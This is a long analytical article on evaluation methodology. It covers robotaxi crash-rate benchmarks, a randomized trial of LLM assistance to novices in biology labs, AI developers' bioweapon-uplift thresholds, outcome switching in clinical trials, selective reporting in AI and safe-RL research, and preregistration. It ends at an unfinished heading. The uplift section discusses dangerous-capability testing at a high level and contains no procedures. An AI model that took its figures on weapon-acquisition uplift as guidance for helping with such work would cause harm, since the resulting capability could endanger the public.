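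Some correction for under-reporting is fair, because Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. But the 32% estimate of under-reporting is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. The airbag and serious-injury figures have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

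The human baseline also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, but it would seem twice as bad as the human drivers if it were compared with their crash rate. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

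### Which contacts count as crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, left the human police figures uncorrected and cut down the list of robotaxi incidents instead. They read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Their headline figure, a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo, counts the incidents they marked "yes" or "maybe". Their data also show what other choices would have produced, against a human rate of 4.06 per million miles:

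| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is a poor comparison because it compares every crash Waymo had to report, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. The other two comparisons are defensible, and Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to Waymo. As a check on their judgements, they found that the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged "yes", 42% of those judged "maybe" and 16% of those judged "no", so the judgements were sensible but far from exact.

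### San Francisco under two benchmarks

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a difference of about 1.2, whereas Waymo's own figures imply 3.1 fewer crashes per million miles. Predictions of how many injury crashes a larger fleet would prevent would therefore differ by a factor of about 2.6, depending on which analysis was used. The two analyses cover different years and cities, and Teoh and colleagues generally didn't count a complaint of pain as an injury if the person then left the scene.

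The disagreement is greatest in San Francisco.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |

San Francisco has the highest human crash rate of the three cities in Waymo's benchmark but the lowest in the benchmark from Teoh and colleagues. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of 1.47 of this 5.3-fold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's benchmark therefore fits the cars' routes better, but it depends on more modelling. The city reductions in the last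 column are imprecise because they are based on 5, 2 and 7 Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this result, but the wide comparison area is at least as likely an explanation. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 25 Waymo crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 58%.

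Waymo's benchmark has also changed. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles for the period to October 2023. The current rate is 3.77, a third higher, mainly because Waymo has added cities and now weights the districts. Comparing Waymo's percentage reductions from different years can therefore be misleading.

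### Crash types and empty cars

The 82% figure averages very different kinds of crash. According to Waymo, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while its cars had 15, or 96% fewer. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a 48% reduction. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, so it is compatible with no difference.

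*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage, which most companies don't publish. It can't show who crashes more often, but it can show which findings depend on definitions. Under every definition tried, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

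Other differences disappeared or reversed. Among crashes that involved an injury, an airbag or a tow truck, backing crashes appeared to make up a share 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But operators tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes were left, and the share of sideswipes between cars traveling in the same direction fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

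Many robotaxis also have nobody inside to be injured. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. In Jang's comparison of more serious crashes, someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when only crashes with an occupied car are counted. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless injury rates.

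These figures give a rough test of how much the 82% depends on its assumptions. The third row below multiplies Waymo's injury rate by the ratio of 44% to 28%, as if every car had been occupied.

| Change to Waymo's comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo car occupied | 72% |
| Both changes | 59% |

The last two rows are approximate because Jang's data cover several companies and end in 2024, and because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them. The rows are probably also too harsh on Waymo. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Having nobody in the car to injure is also a real benefit, unless empty trips add to traffic. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but only a much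 larger error would remove it.

### Which human driver?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers to measure their effect on the roads as they are now. That is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if their trips replace ordinary driving. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog called this average a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe".

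If sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction measured against them would be 64% instead of 82%. A driver would need a crash rate below about 18% of the average to do better than Waymo. Waymo has used an attentive, unimpaired driver as a baseline in simulations, but it can't calculate such drivers' real crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

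*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that used both all drivers and a narrower group, people in newer cars, as baselines. Waymo's claims for property damage and bodily injury were 88% and 92% lower than for all drivers, and 86% and 90% lower than for people in newer cars. This implies that newer cars had 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. That difference would matter a lot for a system only slightly better than average, but it hardly affects a reduction this large.

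For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber, the best baseline is a ride-hail driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made that comparison in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise, which later stopped its driverless service, had a significantly higher one. The early data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but they are a good reason not to extend Waymo's results to other companies.

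### Tesla's figures and the RAVE checklist

For years Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, alongside a much lower figure for all American drivers. Critics objected that people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and that Teslas were newer than the average car. Tesla counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure came from police reports.

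Differences in where people drive can make Autopilot look safer than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 3 on other roads. If 30% of all driving is on freeways, the average is 2.4. If 90% of Autopilot driving is on freeways, its rate would be 1.2 even if Autopilot had no effect, and someone could report that it halved crashes. Tesla's huge fleet doesn't correct for this, because more miles reduce only the error due to chance.

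Autopilot also needs a human supervisor, so Tesla's figures compared people driving with the system to people driving without it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that supervised systems carry their own risks, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence for or against the safety of Tesla's supervised driving.

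The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) gives good practice for these comparisons. Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations published it in 2025, and work is under way to turn it into an international standard. It recommends aligning the two sets of data as closely as possible, especially where robotaxi companies and human drivers report different crashes. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, the measure Tesla used. In an example Waymo quotes from the checklist, two systems each add 250,000 miles between crashes. The system that goes from 750,000 to a million miles has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while the one that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 has 50% fewer.

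The RAVE checklist can't settle every choice, though. Waymo and IIHS both drew on it, and two of the IIHS researchers helped write it, yet the human injury rates they use for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Following RAVE makes such differences easier to trace, but researchers still have to justify choosing one benchmark over another.

### A trial with 153 novices

A driverless car replaces the human driver, but a chatbot might make a person more capable, an effect researchers call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through five tasks that used harmless materials but required skills that could be misused.

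The 76 people in the control group could search the internet, watch videos and read forums, but could not use AI or ask anyone for help. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

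Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the primary outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Few people met this outcome because, unlike most composite endpoints in medicine, it required three successes from the same person.

Other measures mostly favoured the AI group:

| Measure | AI group | Control group | Comparison |
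|---|---|---|---|
| Most often completed core task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Intermediate steps that a larger share reached | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | |

Each of these results needs some caution. The researchers devised the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished. Excluding people who dropped out can unbalance randomised groups, although here it left 64 in each. The 21 to 1 split across steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than no benefit, and Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps with a typical task at about 86%.

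### What the null result leaves open

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Completion was much rarer. At the rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed a doubling nearly two times out of three and a tripling about a quarter of the time.

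The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. For a group that starts at 6.6%, the upper end would mean a success rate of about 17%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That describes the observed rates well, but the primary result can't support that conclusion if a doubling would count as substantial.

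To show that the added risk is small, researchers would need a non-inferiority margin, as in drug trials. If the margin were a doubling, this trial would fail, because its interval extends to 2.62. By the usual approximation, a trial with the same control rate would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if AI had no effect.

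The trial is still useful because it shows that those models are unlikely to give the average novice a fivefold or tenfold uplift. But the average novice may not be the person to worry about, since one unusually capable user could do great harm. The participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

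### Significance tests and uplift thresholds

An earlier dispute was about how strong evidence of uplift must be. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was too strict.

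The usual correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with five measures each would have to reach 1%. This is too severe when the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness do, because they don't give five independent chances of a false alarm. A strict test protects patients from useless drugs in a drug trial, but it makes a real danger easier to miss in a test for dangerous capabilities. Hong and colleagues did not correct their results for individual tasks, reasoning that each task measured a distinct skill. That was reasonable for a study of risk, but it means a result just below 5% is weak evidence by itself.

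Anthropic has used multiples of the control group's score to help decide which safeguards a model needs. In its May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored about 25% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and people with the model scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a multiple of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. It judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

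Unlike a p-value, a multiple connects the test to a decision, but it depends heavily on the control group's score. If the people without the model had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15, above the lower threshold. If they had scored 30%, it would have been 2.1. With a control score of 25%, a fivefold uplift is impossible, because a perfect score would be only four times as high. Absolute scores for both groups, with their intervals, would let readers see how secure the multiple is.

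The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because the trial's multiple compares the chance of finishing laboratory work, while Anthropic's compares scores for written plans. The slightly lower number therefore doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold.

The tools allowed to the control group matter as much as its skill. Blocking AI but allowing the rest of the internet is a good way to isolate what the models add, and it reflects what novices could do before chatbots. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as the most helpful resource, so a control group without videos would probably have done worse, making the models look more dangerous. A control group that could ask an experienced friend would probably have done better. A government worried about isolated amateurs needs a comparison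 in which neither group has such help, while one worried about organised groups needs a comparison in which both groups have expert help.

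## What happens when outcomes are chosen after the results are known?

When researchers choose a cost limit, a metric or a comparison group after seeing the results, luck can influence the choice. Some of the reasonable ways to compare two methods will favour the new method by chance, and those are the most likely to end up in the paper. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher whose method passes at one limit and fails at another can usually think of a good reason to prefer the limit it passed.

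### The arithmetic of several tries

Suppose a new method is no safer than the old one, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* tests is

$$1-0.95^k$$

If a method has no real effect, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for 20. Five cost limits and four metrics already make 20 combinations, before anyone varies the tasks, the baselines or the checkpoint.

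The 64% figure is too high for that example because all 20 tests would use the same trained policies. A policy that happens to have a low cost will look good at several limits and on several metrics. False successes therefore tend to occur together, and a larger share of experiments have none. The table shows the effect for 20 tests with normally distributed results, assuming every pair of tests has the same correlation.

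| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9 between tests, the chance of at least one false positive is almost three times the nominal 5%. Readers who knew about all 20 tests could require stronger evidence from each one, but they can't do this if they see only one limit and one metric.

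The choice of definition can matter just as much with real data. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study that analysed the same trial with eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The case study showed that convenient definitions were available, but not that the original researchers had picked one.

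### Audits of medical trials

COMPare, the audit by Goldacre and colleagues, covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. The team compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Of the 915 outcomes in those plans, 386 were missing from the papers. The trialists also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, and declared only about one in seven of their additions.

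Most other audits look only at the primary outcome. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues compared trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology with their registry entries. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined cancer drug trials whose primary outcome was a substitute for survival, such as the time until a tumour grew. In 11 of the 39 trials with a switch, the trial's researchers had replaced a clinical outcome with one of these substitutes.

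*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) did the same for drug treatments of COVID-19. Of the 104 trials that had switched primary outcomes, 39 reported an entirely different one and 21 changed only its timing or metric. Sixteen of the 104 justified the change. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) drew on every saved version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university hospitals and compared a random sample with the published papers. A more recent audit of gastroenterology trials, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found that researchers most often changed when they measured the outcome.

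| Audit | What counted as a change | Trials affected |
|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | Any undeclared change to any outcome | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Holst and colleagues | Any change to a primary outcome at any stage | 161 of 292 (55%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | A primary outcome added, removed or altered | 104 of 212 (49%) |
| Mathieu and colleagues | Primary outcome differs from the registered one | 46 of 147 (31%) |
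| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | Major change to a primary outcome | 76 of 285 (27%) |
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | Major or minor change to a primary outcome | 39 of 216 (18%) |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted. The trials in COMPare had an average of 12 secondary outcomes, which gave them many chances to depart from the plan. Only 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. In the German sample, the share of trials with a change falls from 55% to 23% if only major changes count, such as dropping a primary outcome or promoting a secondary one.

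The discrepancy rate an audit finds also depends on which version of the registry entry the auditors use, because researchers can edit an entry during a trial and even after it. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 audits in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. The median discrepancy rate was 41% in the six audits that used outcomes registered before the trial began, and 26% in the 18 that used the current entry. Some researchers had apparently changed the entry to match the paper. In 14% of the German trials, the paper agreed with the latest entry, and the change was visible only in older versions.

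The audits also covered different kinds of trial. The cancer audit excluded 74 trials because their papers mentioned no registration, so its low rate may reflect the practices of more careful researchers. Changes were easier to justify than usual in the COVID-19 trials, because doctors were learning about the disease while the trials were running.

Pooling the audits doesn't remove these differences. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 audits and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a changed primary outcome, but its predicted range for a new audit was 10% to 68%. Many of the audits didn't record whether researchers had disclosed their changes, so the pooled figure may include some changes that were properly explained, though probably not many. Of the 161 German trials with a change, two disclosed it in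 the paper, and a second COVID-19 audit, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, found no justification for any of 45 discrepancies.

The review by Prieto and colleagues, published in November 2026, also gives a figure of about a third. It is a narrative review without a systematic search, so it adds little weight to that figure, but it includes evidence on both sides. One audit of 82 stroke trials found selective reporting in 88% of them. Another sampled 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, found a protocol or registry record for only 123, and rated six of those 123 at high risk of bias in the primary outcome. Both findings can be right, because changing an outcome does not always bias the result. The other 477 trials are harder to interpret, because without a protocol or registry record nobody can tell whether they were better or worse.

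### Do the changes favour good results?

If researchers changed outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, the changes should make their treatments look better about as often as they make them look worse. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction in 23 of their 46 cases, and 19 of those changes favoured a statistically significant result. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time. Prieto and colleagues describe a later set of trials from high-impact journals, in which 54 of 82 assessable changes (66%) favoured significance.

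Jones and colleagues found a lower share across eight audits, with a median of 50% of changes favouring significant results. They consider this an underestimate, because auditors often could not tell whether a change did so. Mathieu's figure falls from 83% to 41% when such unclear changes are included in the total. The evidence therefore supports a bias towards significant results but does not establish its size.

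A 2019 analysis of 389 trials found that a third had changed a registered primary outcome and that these trials reported larger benefits on average. This is only an association, since trials that change their outcomes may differ in other ways.

American law requires many researchers who run clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, in addition to any journal paper. Among 110 trials with results in both places, the number of serious adverse events differed in 38, and in 33 of those the registry listed more than the paper. No comparable second record exists for checking the harm rates that AI developers publish.

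Commercial interest doesn't explain the pattern well. In the cancer audit, 10% of the trials with for-profit funding had switched outcomes, compared with 22% of those with non-profit funding. Companies may plan their trials more carefully, or they may leave more of their failures unpublished. But in the German data, discrepant registry entries were more common among industry-sponsored trials. Most of the audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed found no clear link with funding.

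### How editors and trialists answered COMPare

The COMPare team wrote a correction letter about each of the 58 misreported trials. The journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, and no other trial received a formal correction.

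Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* argued that they lacked the space to report every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the papers had added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also suggested that interested readers could compare a trial's paper with its plan themselves, but Goldacre's team had found that this took between one and seven hours per trial.

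COMPare accepted any change of outcome that researchers declared in the paper. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* still made a more serious objection, that COMPare seemed to treat every change as bad science. They wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". A rule that forced researchers to keep a poor outcome would do harm, but COMPare did not apply such a rule. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they considered vague and often out of date. None of the five *Annals* trials in the audit had a public protocol from before the trial began.

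Twenty trial teams replied to the published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed their replies in a companion paper. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Others said that running trials was hard work, that they had no motive to mislead, or that the changes did not affect the main result. The last claim may often be true, but readers cannot check it without the missing results.

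The PATHWAY-2 trialists, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a better argument. They said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, the results could hardly have guided their choice, and COMPare didn't need to require that outcomes date from before the start of the trial to prevent that bias. The COMPare team answered that reporting rules require the paper to declare any change made after the start. It had also found several conflicting sets of outcomes for this trial in public records. The trialists could have declared the change in a sentence or two and let readers judge the timing for themselves.

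Another dispute was over how to count outcomes. A trial in the *BMJ* measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and COMPare counted 21 undeclared secondary outcomes because it treated each time point separately. The trialists thought this exaggerated the problem. They were right that 21 readings of a few scales are not 21 unrelated outcomes, just as 20 correlated tests don't carry the 64% false-positive risk of 20 independent ones. But a researcher who can choose among time points can still report the most flattering one. The audit's headline figure of 58 out of 67 trials is safer to quote than its total of added outcomes because it depends less on how time points are counted.

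### When a change is justified

Changing a planned outcome can make a trial more accurate. One team had planned to report how long patients stayed in hospital, but instead reported survivors' length of stay and the time to death separately. This was sensible, because a treatment that killed patients early would shorten the average stay and appear beneficial. Goldacre and colleagues objected because the paper never mentioned the change.

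The same problem can arise with robots. In a simulator that ends an episode when the robot falls, a robot that falls at step 50 has little time to accumulate any other cost. Researchers who noticed this after the experiment would be right to report falls separately or switch to cost per step, but they should also give the original total, because the new measure might happen to favour their method.

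Sometimes the planned measurement becomes impossible. Another team whose trial COMPare checked left out a test of liver damage because the blood samples had broken down and the data were incomplete. The team explained this only after COMPare's correction letter.

Editors and reviewers rarely seem to ask for a new primary outcome. In *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) surveyed trial authors who had published in 18 leading journals. Of the 258 who replied, eight (3%) said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome. One of them had to present a single primary outcome although the protocol specified two. Requests for extra analyses were much more common, at 36%, and most of the resulting papers did not mark these analyses as unplanned. Only 29% of those surveyed responded, so the true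 rates could be different, but peer review is unlikely to explain why a third of trials changed their primary outcome.

A change of outcome is easiest to defend if the researchers made it before seeing any results by group, for a reason that would have applied whatever the results were. A later change can still be an improvement, but the researchers need to disclose it and, where possible, also report the result for the original outcome. Readers should treat the new result as a finding to test again.

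### Evidence from AI research

Auditors can't count switched outcomes in AI research without published plans to compare papers against. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* reviews 89 articles covering medicine, dentistry, physical therapy, psychology and economics, but not computer science. For AI, the available evidence is about motives, opportunities and a few known cases.

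*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) argues that researchers who introduce an algorithm have a reason to report the datasets on which it does best, because they have to show a significant improvement. The paper proposes a p-value that accounts for this selection. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), by Leech and colleagues, lists more than 40 ways to obtain a misleading result, including training on test questions and weakening a baseline. It gives examples where possible but does not measure how common the practices are.

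*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) estimates how much a model's reported performance could rise if researchers ran it with several seeds and reported only the best result. It measured performance by the AUC, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Luck alone would produce this pattern, because the best of 100 random draws is on average 1.63 times as far above the mean as the best of 10, which matches the ratio of 0.026 to 0.016. The effect shrinks as datasets grow, because larger datasets leave less noise to exploit. These figures do not show how many researchers choose seeds after seeing the results.

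The clearest case of selective disclosure comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best rating among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be real, and releasing the best version is ordinary product development. The bias comes from publishing the same score used to choose the version, and rating that version again with new votes would remove it. Because Chatbot Arena measures what users like, the case shows that developers had this opportunity and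 used it, but not that they do the same with safety tests.

Gringras's study of language models is one of the few safety evaluations with a registered plan. Without that plan, readers of the earlier version would have had no reason to suspect that its keyword scoring was a change.

No one appears to have audited how safety outcomes change between versions of AI preprints, or which safety tests developers drop from one model's report to the next. Both audits would be feasible, since preprint servers keep old versions and most developers leave old reports online. But an audit of preprints might find little even if switching were common. Kapp and colleagues compared preprints of the COVID-19 trials with the later journal articles and found no change in outcome switching, because the trial researchers had already switched outcomes before they made anything public. Comparing model reports would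 be more informative, because each report shows which tests the developer once considered worth publishing. Even then, a developer may have dropped a test for a legitimate reason, such as every new model getting a perfect score.

### Safe reinforcement learning

No study has shown that researchers in safe reinforcement learning choose their cost limits, metrics, tasks or seeds after seeing the results. The rescored tables and sweeps over cost limits show that such choices can reverse a ranking, but not when the researchers made them. Without an agreed standard, honest researchers would also choose different limits, such as 10 in one paper and 25 in another.

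Choosing which tasks to report after seeing the results can make an algorithm look much better than it is. Suppose a new algorithm is exactly as good as its rival, so that each has an even chance of winning on any task, and that the tasks are independent. If the researchers name six Safety Gym tasks in advance, the new algorithm has a 1.6% chance of winning all six. If they run all 18 constrained tasks and then choose six to report, they have a 95% chance of finding at least six wins.

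Researchers can also choose which seeds to report after seeing the results. In CRAX, the confidence interval for five seeds extended about 22% either side of the mean, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 18%. With that much variation, training ten seeds and reporting the best five would raise the average score by about 13%. More test episodes would not remove this advantage, as a larger test set would for a classifier.

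Shared benchmarks restrict some of these choices. Researchers who use every task in DSRL, with its standard cost limits and score, cannot pick a limit that suits their method. They can still decide how long to tune the method and which runs to discard as failures, and a published table of averages would not show those decisions.

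## Does preregistration work, and would it work in AI research?

Researchers can publish a plan and then ignore it, as COMPare found in most of the trials it checked. A plan may still discourage them from changing an outcome, and it lets readers notice when they do. Most studies of whether plans change what researchers report have compared registered research with unregistered research. The three best-known comparisons did not assign registration at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of each result.

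### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication. Nearly all trials of this size get published, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the drop.

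The drop is too large to be chance, but other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials used tougher comparisons, but the share with a placebo was about the same (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing its trials.

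The primary outcomes also changed, but this explains little of the drop in successes. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials used measurements such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival, compared with 4 of the 25 later trials. Among the trials that instead counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The timing of registration is a more serious problem. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so many of those 18 probably enrolled patients before they could register. A team that registered late may still have chosen its outcome before seeing any results, but a registration date doesn't prove this if it only precedes the paper.

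The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as their main one, up to 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same rate as before 2000. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the earlier researchers switched outcomes this way. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish a cause.

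Cancer research provides a counterexample. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, after allowing for trial size, blinding and industry funding. One explanation it offers is that researchers registered early when they expected a good result.

### The jump at the 5% threshold

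In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) used a test that does not require knowing how many treatments work. If researchers report everything, results that just reach significance should be about as common as results that just miss it. A surplus of results that just reach significance suggests researchers adjusted some analyses or left out some near misses.

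They took 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials in the American registry and converted each to a z-score,

$$z=-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 5% corresponds to a z-score of 1.96. All the trials had registered eventually, but 1,206 of them did so only after the trial had begun. Among these late registrations, results were 54% more common just above the threshold than just below it. Among the 3,604 trials that registered on time, there was no detectable jump. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense because a trial's success seldom depends on them.

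Among results within 0.2 of the threshold, 63% of those from late registrations were significant, compared with about 55% of those from timely ones. Careful sponsors might both register on time and report honestly, so this gap could reflect the sponsors rather than registration. Decker and Ottaviani therefore compared trials by the same sponsor. The gap widened to between 10 and 12 percentage points, though it was then significant only at the 10% level. Within 0.1 of the threshold, the gap within sponsors disappears or reverses, depending on which other factors the analysis includes. This may be noise, because only 512 results lie in that narrower band before any exclusions, but the comparison within sponsors is weaker evidence than the jump itself.

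Late registration also allows a team to see a disappointing result and never register the trial. That would produce the same shortage of near misses as changing outcomes would, and the method cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is also selective, since only 9.5% of eligible trials reported an exact p-value for a primary outcome.

Trials registered on time could still have switched outcomes, even though their p-values show no jump at the significance threshold. If a team replaces a failed outcome with one that has a p-value of 0.001, the new result is too far from the threshold to contribute to a jump. This may be why Decker and Ottaviani found no sign of manipulation in registered trials, while audits that compared papers with their plans found changed primary outcomes in about a third of the papers.

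### Registered Reports

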